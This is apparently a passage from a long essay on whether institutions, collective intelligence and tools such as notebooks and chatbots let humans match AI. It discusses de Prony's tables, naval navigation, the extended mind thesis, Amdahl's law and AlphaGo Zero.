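Cheaper books can make this limit more important. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scholar must work 100 hours to obtain a book and needs 10 hours to read it. Printing then cuts the work needed to obtain the book to one hour.

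| | Total time per book | Time if the scholar read twice as fast | Time saved by faster reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before printing | 110 hours | 105 hours | 5 percent |
| After printing | 11 hours | 6 hours | 45 percent |

Printing makes a scholar ten times as productive without changing the scholar's brain. But it also makes a faster brain more valuable, because reading now takes up most of the scholar's time.

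## How institutions combine many brains, and what limits them

When there are more books than anyone can read, people can divide the reading among themselves. Universities, companies, navies and government offices divide mental work this way. Together their members can know far more than any one of them and work on many parts of a problem at once. But each member still has to learn a part, tell others about it and eventually hand it over to someone new.

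### A factory for logarithms

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony directed one of the largest calculations anyone had attempted. Revolutionary France had adopted decimal units, even for angles, which made its trigonometric tables useless, and the government wanted new ones more impressive than any before. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, his 1824 account, he recalls realising that he would not live long enough to finish by the usual methods. He then opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at a passage on how pin-makers divide their work, and decided to divide the work of producing logarithms in the same way.

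De Prony divided the work between three kinds of people:

- A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas.
- Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to work out the top line of each sheet.
- A larger group of clerks filled in the other 99 lines by addition and subtraction.

The clerks could do this because of the *method of differences*. The formula *x*² + *x* + 41, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage later used to test a calculating machine, shows how it works:

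| *x* | Value | Increase from the previous value | Change in the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The last column is always 2, so a clerk can find the next value with two additions: 8 + 2 = 10, and 61 + 10 = 71. The clerk doesn't have to multiply or even know the formula. Logarithms are less regular, but over a short stretch a clerk can approximate them very closely with a few more columns.

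De Prony wrote that each clerk did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and that at most 1 percent of the 2.3 million numbers came directly from formulas. Everything was calculated twice as a check. He also noticed that the least intelligent clerks tended to make the fewest mistakes.

But he exaggerated the size of his workforce. He claimed 70 or 80 clerks in 1824 and even more later. *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) uses salary records to show that there were probably never more than 20 or 25. Roegel estimates that the main tables took about 8,000 days of clerks' work. One clerk working 250 days a year would have needed 32 years, even with the method of differences, while the team took about three, from 1793 to 1796.

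In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, Babbage explained that dividing mental work also lets an employer pay for exactly the skill each step requires, rather than paying a mathematician to do sums. He also saw that a machine could do the clerks' part. Using de Prony's inflated numbers, he estimated that it would reduce the staff from 96 to 12. The mathematicians would still have to understand the whole method, because dividing the work had only relieved them of the parts that needed no understanding.

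The project also depended on money. The collapse of France's paper currency stopped the printing, and the full tables stayed in manuscript.

### A crew that knows where its ship is

De Prony's clerks could mostly work alone, but many jobs require people to combine information as they work. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied one such job, navigation, on US Navy ships in the 1980s. Shalizi's *Naval Collective Intelligence* explains how a crew near land found its position. Sailors measured the direction of three landmarks, and a plotter drew a line on the chart through each landmark in the measured direction. The three lines formed a small triangle that showed roughly where the ship was.

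On the open sea, one person usually did all the navigation. Near the shore, the Navy wanted a new position every few minutes, and Seifert and Hutchins write in *Learning from Error* that the work could then be too much for any individual. The sailors taking bearings could see the landmarks but not the chart, while the plotter worked from the numbers they reported.

The crews made a surprising number of mistakes but caught almost all of them within the team. A wrong bearing usually made the triangle larger, which the plotter could see. Plotters had also started out taking bearings, so when a bearing looked strange, they knew from experience what might have gone wrong. But this overlap required several people to learn the same skills, and the team had to keep teaching those skills because experienced members kept leaving.

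*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship's crew that lost an important navigational instrument while entering a harbour and suddenly had to do much more arithmetic for each bearing. After a chaotic period, the crew settled without a plan into an efficient new division of labour, largely because each person adjusted to what the others were doing. Hutchins argues that the team found this solution before any of its members understood it.

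*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of ship navigation, concludes that groups have mental abilities that nobody could predict from their members' abilities alone. Shalizi objects that everything in the study still seems to happen in somebody's head. The chart, for example, is an aid that the person in charge reads, not a thought belonging to the ship. Shalizi also points out that the evidence comes from one task on a couple of ships, and that a single person could do this task with enough time.

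Shalizi's objection seems right about group minds, but the crew was still more capable than any one member because it could do several things at once. It needed good procedures as well as enough people. In a computer simulation, Hutchins found that more communication didn't always improve a group's conclusions.

### The cost of talking

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. The same arithmetic helped scholars with more books, because it gave them more ideas to compare, but it makes more work for people who have to keep one another informed.

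If every pair of people in a group needs to talk for ten minutes a week, each person in a group of 10 spends an hour and a half on these conversations. In a group of 100, each spends 16.5 hours. In a group of 300, each would spend almost 50 hours, leaving no time for other work.

A hierarchy reduces the time people spend talking to each other. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are 45 pairs in each team and 45 pairs of leaders, or 495 in total, a tenth as many as before. An ordinary member still spends an hour and a half a week talking, and a leader spends three hours.

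But the leaders can't pass on everything. Suppose each team makes 100 discoveries and its leader has time to report ten. If solving a problem requires combining one particular discovery from each of two teams, and the leaders choose at random, the chance that both report the right one is 1 in 100. Real leaders choose better than that, but a discovery may look unimportant until someone sees it alongside the other team's.

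Shared documents can also replace many conversations, but everyone has to find time to read them, and newcomers have more to catch up on. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because the existing staff have to train them and everyone has more people to coordinate with.

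Coordination takes the most effort when the parts of a problem depend on one another. De Prony's clerks needed little coordination because each could fill in a sheet without knowing what was on anyone else's. A team designing an aircraft can't divide the work as cleanly, because a heavier engine may require a different wing.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. Four young players recommended moves, anyone could post analysis on a public forum, and the team had a day to vote on each move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

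Yudkowsky discusses this game in his reply to Chollet for MIRI. One player beat opponents with thousands of times as much brain tissue, so he infers that human brains combine inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information between them. On this view, an artificial mind wouldn't need the computing power of a thousand brains to outperform a thousand people.

The World team played well against Kasparov. He said he had never put so much effort into a game, although the team's four advisers were all far weaker players than he was. For much of the game, voters followed the advice of one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, who worked closely with other analysts on the forum. The group seems to have played well above its advisers' usual level, partly because one person combined its ideas.

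A single game is also weak evidence of who was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each wins a quarter of them, so one win could easily be chance. Kasparov could read his opponents' discussions on the forum, and late in the game one of Krush's recommendations didn't reach the voters in time. A smaller team with a better way of making decisions might have done better. The game does show that tens of thousands of people with months to think can still lose to one exceptional person.

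### Do groups have a general intelligence?

If some groups are better than others at almost everything, it matters whether this comes from the members' intelligence or from how they work together. Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, making moral judgments and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of two studies, a single *collective-intelligence factor* accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in scores.

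This factor was only weakly correlated with the members' average or highest intelligence scores. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when members shared the conversation more evenly. Groups with more women also did better, mostly because the women scored higher on the emotion-reading test.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns or having more women. That same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether the tasks shared a single general factor.

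Woolley and her collaborators responded in 2021 with a much larger analysis, led by Christoph Riedl. They combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups, again found a general factor, and concluded that how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. An analysis this large makes the factor hard to dismiss entirely, but researchers still dispute how much individual intelligence matters.

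The cultural objection would be stronger if the members' intelligence hardly mattered, because better brains might then add little to a team. But these experiments mostly had strangers work together for a few hours on tasks that needed little specialised knowledge. All the members were also within the normal human range, so the experiments are weak evidence about what a far more capable member would add.

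### The burden of knowledge

Scientists and inventors have to learn a lot before they can work in a team. Chollet himself noted that as knowledge grows, researchers train for longer and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky replied that this reflects a weakness of human brains, which can't hold all the knowledge or copy it into the next generation.

The economist Benjamin Jones calls the problem the *burden of knowledge*. Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, used a large set of data on inventors to show that they were making their first inventions later, specialising more and working more in teams. His explanation has three steps:

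1. New inventors have more to learn than earlier ones did.
2. They can study for longer, learn a narrower subject, or do some of both.
3. If they learn a narrower subject, they need more colleagues to cover the rest.

Inventors in fields with more existing knowledge specialise more and work more in teams, but they don't start much later than inventors in other fields. Jones suggests that people avoid careers with unusually long training unless the pay makes up for it, so inventors in these fields mostly adapt by specialising.

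Specialising makes connections between topics harder to find. Someone who knows ten topics can look for connections between 45 pairs of them. If two specialists split those topics evenly, each can compare only ten pairs alone. The other 25 pairs combine a topic one specialist knows with a topic the other knows, so they can find those connections only by talking to each other.

Training also takes up part of a career. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and other famous inventors. He estimated that those at the end of the twentieth century were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas than those at its start, and that they didn't make up for the delay by being more productive later in life. In *Age and scientific genius* (2014), Jones, Reedy and Weinberg add that the age at which people make great discoveries varies widely, so some still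 make them young.

Teams have grown outside invention too. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi reported in 2007 that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. But larger teams don't necessarily mean there is more to learn. Expensive equipment takes more people to run, and travel and email have made it easier to work together. Universities may also have lengthened training for reasons unrelated to how much students need to know.

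New knowledge can reduce the burden of learning when it replaces something harder. Astronomers, for example, no longer have to master Ptolemy's model of the planets. The burden grows only if useful knowledge accumulates faster than people find simpler ways to teach it.

### Are the easy discoveries gone?

Research has become much more expensive for the same rate of progress. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology or economy by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and wages.

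For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Bloom's team estimated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, the number of researchers had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. The team also found that progress per researcher had declined in medical research and in work on crop yields.

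Steady percentage growth is a demanding standard, however. Going from 1 million transistors to 2 million adds a thousand times as many as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each researcher could achieve as much as before in absolute terms and still look less productive by this measure.

We would also expect the decline if people made the easy discoveries first. In that case, better education and larger teams wouldn't fully solve the problem, and an artificial mind would face harder discoveries too. If the main problem is instead how much researchers have to learn, a mind that learned faster and remembered more would have a large advantage. Both explanations can be true, and Bloom's data can't separate them.

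The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a better test. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead of the West in some subjects, but Western mathematicians had seen little of their work. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis (2016) found that after 1990, teams grew more in these subjects than in those where Soviet mathematicians had done less. Researchers in the subjects where the Soviets had led also became more specialised. Theoretical mathematics needs no expensive equipment, so this is good evidence that having more to learn leads people to specialise and work together. It doesn't show how much this slows progress overall.

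Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research*. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had, and this penalty grew over five decades. This fits the burden of knowledge, since newcomers to a field have more to catch up on. But readers and reviewers may also be less willing to trust an outsider.

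Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) question whether ideas have become harder to find at all. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they followed patenting by American companies over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, and the link between patents and company growth stayed fairly stable. They found that growth had weakened for reasons unrelated to patenting. More patents may not mean more good ideas, but they also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents.

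The evidence that training has lengthened and expertise has narrowed is therefore stronger than the evidence that either is the main reason growth has slowed. An artificial mind that could learn several fields quickly would avoid the long training and some of the coordination among specialists. How much this would speed up science depends partly on how many easy discoveries are left.

### When an expert leaves

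An institution can outlive its members, but it loses much of what they know when they leave or die. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) found that after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and didn't recover. The dead scientists had published their findings, so the co-authors had probably lost something that wasn't in the papers, such as a source of new ideas.

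Losing an expert can also help a field. In a later study of 452 such deaths, Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that scientists who hadn't worked with the star published about 8 percent more in the star's field afterwards, and that their papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited. Some outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive.

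Institutions can therefore greatly increase how much people know collectively and how much they can do at once. But they can't enable one person to consider everything the group knows, and each expert's replacement still needs years of training.

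## Whether a person and their tools count as one mind

A navigator can do much more with a chart than without one. Some philosophers also accept the *extended mind thesis*, the claim that objects outside the body, such as a chart or a notebook, can be literal parts of a person's mind.

Counting a person's tools as part of their mind doesn't change what the person can do or how quickly, so the thesis matters less to the comparison between humans and AI than it first appears to. It seems to support the cultural objection because, if it is true, comparing an AI with a brain alone leaves out part of the human.

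### Otto and Inga

*The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), begins with Tetris players, who can rotate a shape in their heads or press a button to rotate it on the screen. A future player might have a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. Using the implant seems to be a kind of thinking, but the implant does the same job as the button. The main difference is that the implant is inside the skull and the button is outside it.

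Clark and Chalmers conclude that a person's mind can extend beyond the skull. They propose a test that philosophers now call the *parity principle*: if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

Their best-known example applies this idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because he relies on his notebook just as she relies on her memory.

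Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so would walk there. They infer that the two men have different beliefs, although everything inside their skins is the same.

An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that we could also say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, and then consults it. We don't say this because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto uses his notebook just as automatically.

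Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- **Constant availability:** Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without checking it when it might be relevant.
- **Easy access:** He can find what he needs without difficulty.
- **Automatic trust:** He accepts what he reads there.
- **Past endorsement:** He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

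Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed stored information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may acquire some ordinary beliefs without noticing. Even without that condition, the others exclude a lot. Clark says that a book in his home library wouldn't count, and that other people usually wouldn't either. A possible exception is the wife of the basketball coach John Wooden. He rarely remembered names, so she recognised people for him at crowded events.

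### Part of the mind, or something it uses?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which they ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and imagine Clark answering, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, treating a thing as part of a system just because the two interact closely. Nerves make muscles contract, for example, but they aren't parts of the muscles.

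Clark says the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because of the job it does for him. He doesn't claim that the notebook itself thinks, and points out that a single neuron doesn't think either. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the thesis commits the fallacy, but they think that an extended mind must, as a whole system, take responsibility for what its symbols mean. It isn't clear that Otto and his notebook meet this standard, because only Otto can notice that an entry is wrong and correct it.

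Adams and Aizawa also argue that thinking must involve *non-derived content*, which is meaning that doesn't depend on social convention. The words "53rd Street" mean something because English speakers agree on how to use them, but nobody has agreed on what the firing of particular neurons should mean. Clark replies that people sometimes solve logic problems by imagining overlapping circles, and that convention determines what the overlap means. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention explains what circles on paper mean, but not how a brain represents them.

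Clark gives a better example, of Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. We would surely call this memory, although the words get their meaning from convention, just as Otto's handwriting does. Adams and Aizawa also accept that some parts of a thought may lack non-derived content. Their objection is therefore strongest when the notebook is closed and weaker when Otto is reading it, because his brain is then interpreting the words.

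In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) objects that notebooks don't behave like memory. People remember a pair of words better if they make up the link between them, and learning a new partner for a word can make the old one harder to remember. Otto's notebook would show neither effect. Rupert thinks psychologists would lose useful generalisations if they grouped the two kinds of storage together. Clark accepts that the details differ, but suspects that systems within the brain differ from one another just as much.

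Rupert prefers a more cautious view, *embedded cognition*, which holds that thinking happens inside the body but depends heavily on things outside it. This view explains how the notebook helps Otto without treating it as part of him.

He adds that psychologists need to study individuals who persist while their surroundings change. A child learns to walk on one floor and later walks on many others. If the first floor had been part of the system that learned, it would be hard to say what the child took to the next room. Children likewise learn language in particular conversations and then use it in new ones.

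This is a good reason to keep the person as a unit for studying development, though not necessarily for studying everything. Clark and Chalmers agree that the skills people carry with them are worth studying separately.

### Would the whole internet count?

Another worry is that the thesis would make people's minds absurdly large. Rupert uses the example of a telephone directory service, which is always available and easy to call, and whose numbers people trust. If those three conditions were enough for belief, anyone who knew how to reach the operator would already believe the correct number for every person listed.

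Requiring past endorsement solves this problem, because Otto has never considered most of those numbers. But Rupert objects that conscious endorsement happens in the brain, so the brain would have a special status after all, and it would be more natural to say that Otto's mind uses the notebook. A defender can accept the special status, since the thesis requires only that some parts of the mind lie outside the body. Rupert grants this, but says it leaves little reason to prefer the thesis to embedded cognition.

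Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail their test, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Clark later said that Google on a phone would fail because people don't automatically believe what they find. Chalmers has been more willing to count the phone itself as part of the mind. In his foreword to a book by Clark, quoted by UnHerd, he wrote of his iPhone, "Parts of it have become parts of me."

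### Tools that do what memory can't

The parity principle encourages people to look for similarities between tools and brains, so every difference looks like an objection to the thesis. The philosophers Richard Menary and John Sutton instead defend it by arguing that tools matter because they differ from the brain and complement it.

*Enacting Media* calls this the "second wave" of the extended mind debate and connects it with *exograms*, a term for records outside the body. People reconstruct the past each time they remember it, and often change it. An exogram is stable, and people can rearrange, copy or share it. Menary emphasises the skills people learn in order to use such records. In long multiplication, for instance, people learn where to write each digit and what to do with it next, so a description of the skill has to include the page as well as the brain. Wilson and Clark, quoted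 in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, call the inner and outer contributions "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary".

This is a good answer to Rupert's point about memory, because a notebook that behaved exactly like memory would be much less useful. It doesn't answer the joke about the pencil, since a violin complements a violinist without being part of the violinist. It also gives the cultural objection only limited support, because the brain must still do whatever the page can't, and a faster brain would do that work faster.

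Kim Sterelny thinks people commonly arrange their surroundings to support their thinking, and that extended minds are at best a rare, extreme case of this. He compares this *scaffolding* to cooking, which does some of the work of digestion, though we don't need to call the pot part of the stomach. A reply, *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* (Greenwood, 2015), explains that Sterelny places each aid along three dimensions: roughly, how much a person can trust it, how closely the person and the aid have adapted to each other, and whether one person or many people use it. Otto's notebook is at the far end of all three. A public library is also reliable, but many people use it and it isn't adapted to any one of them.

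Sterelny also points out that other people can tamper with anything in a shared space, so we have learned to check what we see and hear in ways that we don't check our own memories. Parsell (2005) argues that this conflicts with the condition of automatic trust, since a person who checks a source isn't trusting it automatically. Clark replies that people don't check everything they perceive, which is why stage magic works.

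The idea of scaffolding seems to describe human culture better than the extended mind thesis does. Franklin's crews mostly lacked a community's shared knowledge, not a private notebook. According to Clark, Sterelny thinks such tools add to the brain's work instead of reducing it.

### A chatbot and the four conditions

In a 2025 Nature Communications article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark argues that building thinking systems out of brains and tools is part of human nature. He compares current fears about generative AI with Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. One of his examples is a study of professional Go players, who began to play more original moves after superhuman Go programs appeared, and weren't just copying the programs. Clark also wants people to practise "extended cognitive hygiene", which includes learning when to trust an AI's suggestions.

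The Go study is good evidence that people can learn from an AI, but weaker evidence that the AI became part of their minds, because professionals play their tournament games without it.

Other writers doubt that generative AI is like earlier tools. *The extended hollowed mind* accepts that people often have good reason to hand over calculation or the search for facts, but points out that language models can also combine evidence and evaluate arguments, skills people need to practise. *Outsourcing cognition* goes further and argues that chatbots replace a person's thinking rather than supporting it as notebooks and calculators did. That claim is too general, because the chatbot that gave hints in the Turkish school trial did little harm to students' learning.

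*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) discusses AI that contributes to a piece of writing or a drawing while the person is still making it. Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it, but an AI that finishes his sentence may supply a thought he has never had, and he may then adopt it as what he meant to say.

Today's chatbots meet some of Clark and Chalmers's conditions better than others:

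| Condition | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Yes | Usually, if the network and the service are working |
| Easy access | Yes | Usually, but rewording a question may change the answer |
| Automatic trust | Yes | Only if the user doesn't check |
| Past endorsement | Yes | Only for information the user has already accepted |

If a tool counts as part of a person's mind only when the person trusts it automatically, a chatbot can qualify only for careless users who don't check its answers, and its mistakes then become part of their minds too. The company that runs the chatbot can also change how it answers without the user noticing, which is the kind of outside interference Sterelny described.

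If we drop the requirement of past endorsement, Rupert's telephone problem returns in a worse form. A chatbot user would already believe everything the chatbot would say if asked. If the chatbot would give opposite answers to two versions of a question, the user would believe both answers before asking either version.

A chatbot that stores notes about its user's appointments and decisions resembles Otto's notebook much more closely. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark says he expects people to routinely extend their minds with more personalised AI.

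The four conditions are about beliefs, but a chatbot can also work through a problem. In that role it is more like the Tetris button than the notebook. If a part of the brain did the same reasoning, we would call it thinking. The parity principle may therefore count the chatbot as part of the user's thinking while they work together, even if it never holds the user's beliefs.

### What changes if Otto and his notebook are one system

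Suppose Otto has 100 notes in his notebook and knows that two of them contradict each other, but not which two. Checking all 4,950 pairs at five seconds each would take him almost seven hours. Sorting the notes by topic might shorten the search, but counting the notebook as part of his mind would not. Even if Otto and his notebook form a single system, everything in the notebook must still pass through his eyes and then his limited working memory.

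Clark and Chalmers consider the slow connection between Otto and his notebook only as an objection to saying that he has the belief. They imagine Lucy, another museum-goer, whose brain has an unusually slow link to its own memory. Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, even if she takes longer to recall it. This is a reasonable defence of the thesis, but Lucy and Inga have the same belief even though Inga can use hers faster, so the thesis can't settle how humans compare with AI.

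Clark also concedes that memories change and combine while nobody is consulting them, and that the entries in Otto's notebook do not. Clark thinks this doesn't matter to whether Otto has beliefs. It could matter a great deal to whether Otto has new ideas, because he can get one from two entries only if he reads both and connects them.

Rupert uses conversation to show how severe the problem can become. To follow a discussion, people have to keep track of who has said what. Someone who did this in a notebook would be so busy writing and turning pages that they couldn't keep up, even if the notebook held a far better record than anyone's memory.

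The cultural objection is just as strong even if Otto and his notebook are two separate things. People normally work with their tools, so the aided human is still the right comparison for most practical purposes. We can compare a carpenter who has a saw with a machine that cuts wood without first asking whether the saw is part of the carpenter.

The extended mind would be a poor unit of analysis for the cultural objection because it leaves out most of culture. Clark's account excludes library books and most colleagues, but an aided human can draw on all of these whether or not they meet the four conditions.

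The unit being compared can also be too large. If a person's mind includes the AI they use, then the person matches that AI by definition, and we learn nothing about how much the human part can do. A fair comparison has to specify the human's tools, how much time each side has and what counts as success. The AI should also be able to use files and software if the human can. Once those terms are fixed, the results won't depend on where a philosopher draws the boundary of the mind. Researchers can then look for the step that limits each side, such as reading, remembering or checking.

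### Credit and loss

Whether a tool counts as part of a person affects who deserves credit for what that person knows. Many philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they got it right through their own ability. If a tool can be part of the person, its reliability might count as the person's ability too. Clark, in *What 'Extended Me' knows*, sees a tension here, because a tool seems to become part of someone when they can use it without paying attention to it, but we tend to credit people with knowledge when they take care over their sources.

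If a student's notebook is part of the student's mind, an exam that bans the notebook tests only part of that mind. A teacher may still have good reason to ban it, such as to find out what the student could do if the notebook were lost.

Whether a tool counts as part of someone's mind also affects how we judge its loss. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Stealing Otto's notebook would then be more like injuring his brain than taking his coat. The same reasoning could apply to a company that withdrew an AI model someone relied on as heavily as Otto relies on his notebook. New Scientist reports that Clark worries about how vulnerable people will be if generative AI and other online services become unavailable. An outage could leave people just as helpless even if the AI were only a tool,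 as students were when a reminder they trusted failed to appear.

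## What advantage AI keeps over people with their tools

When a person and an AI can use the same files, search engines and software, the AI's remaining advantage has to come from limits of the brain that those tools don't remove.

| Limit of the brain | Do external aids relieve it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Storing information | Largely | Finding the right record and reading it |
| Exact calculation | Largely, with a computer | Deciding what to calculate and noticing mistakes |
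| How much one mind can connect at once | A little, through diagrams and statistics | About four chunks in mind at a time |
| Speed of step-by-step thought | Only for steps that a machine takes over | The person's own steps take as long as before |
| Exchange with tools | Hardly | Roughly 10 to 50 bits per second |
| Copying a trained skill | No | Each learner needs months or years of practice |

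Chollet claims that people can get a machine's advantages from their tools. He is mostly right about storage and calculation but mostly wrong about the other four limits.

Since 2024, some language models have been able to take in about a million *tokens* (words or parts of words) at once. That is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read. As a model processes each token, it can draw directly on any earlier one. Models still miss connections in very long texts, which reduces this advantage.

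AI's speed advantage is also smaller than the difference in hardware speed. A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 75 words a second, while a person speaks two or three. The model is about 30 times as fast, far below the factor of ten million in Legg's comparison of signal speeds. The gap is smaller because the model does an enormous amount of computing for each token.

### The slowest part of the job

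How much a faster mind helps depends on how much of the job is thinking. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967, and engineers now write *Amdahl's law* as:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours by hand, and software makes 90 of those hours instant. The person still needs ten hours for the rest, so the job goes ten times as fast. Improving the software at its own part can't speed the job up any further. But an AI with the same software that does the remaining ten hours of work in one hour finishes ten times as fast as the person.

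Amdahl's law limits the AI too. If half of a project consists of waiting for experiments, even instant thought only doubles its pace:

| Speed of thought | Speed-up if thinking takes 90 percent of the time | If it takes 50 percent | If it takes 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Instant | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Thinking 1,000 times faster is therefore not much better than thinking ten times faster, unless thinking takes up nearly all the project. But the formula assumes that the work stays the same. A faster thinker might plan experiments more carefully and need fewer of them.

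### Thinking a thousand times faster

Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky tests this by imagining AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster inside a virtual world. They can use computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI might then progress 50 times faster. He thinks giving ordinary researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

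Under Amdahl's law, researchers would have to spend about 98 percent of their time thinking to gain a factor of 50 from thinking 1,000 times faster. They would have to spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for computers to gain a factor of five from faster processors. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so these guesses can't both be true of one fixed way of working. They could both be roughly right if people change their methods to suit whatever is scarce, and Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to run smaller experiments that finish sooner.

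The factor of 50 is only a guess, and AI research is a favourable case because its experiments run on computers. Faster thinking would not shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

### What a language model inherits

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. After each batch of predictions, training adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. Predicting the next line of a proof takes some knowledge of mathematics, so the weights come to hold much of what the writers knew. Later training rewards answers that people rate highly or that pass a program's checks.

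Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, value language models more for capturing the patterns of a whole culture than for imitating how one person thinks. They cite work by Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, who simulated political partisans with a model trained on older text. The simulation could predict the arguments partisans would make in later crises.

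If culture gave humans most of their abilities, then training has passed much of that same culture on to AI. Culture therefore explains little of the difference between an AI and an aided human, just as it explains little of the difference between two scientists with the same education. This seriously weakens the cultural objection, in which culture is an advantage only for humans.

AI doesn't inherit most unwritten human skills. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a long dispute about whether a system that learns only from text can connect words to the things they refer to. Many models now also learn from images, but there is evidence that they combine words and images differently from people.

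An AI model's skills are much easier to pass on than a person's. Developers can copy a trained model's weights as often as they like, and every copy has all the skills of the original. But like the perfect copiers in Henrich's model, the copies don't improve until someone trains them further.

### Go without the human record

A system that learns from human work might never get far beyond it. The game of Go provides the best-known evidence that an AI can do without that work altogether. DeepMind's first version of AlphaGo studied human games before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. In 2017 David Silver and his collaborators introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself:

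1. A neural network looks at the board, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. The program uses these suggestions to look ahead, which usually leads it to a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions get closer to the moves the program chose after looking ahead, and its estimates get closer to the actual result.

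The stronger network then improves the next round of looking ahead. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

Silver's team also trained a similar network only to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and always predicted experts' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. The result shows that predicting experts' moves and playing well are different goals. It doesn't show that human games are a bad starting point, because the network trained on them never went on to play against itself.

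AlphaGo Zero could use all 4.9 million of its Go games to improve a single network. A person who played two games a day would need about 6,700 years to play that many. Human players have together played many more, but no one could learn from more than a tiny fraction of them.

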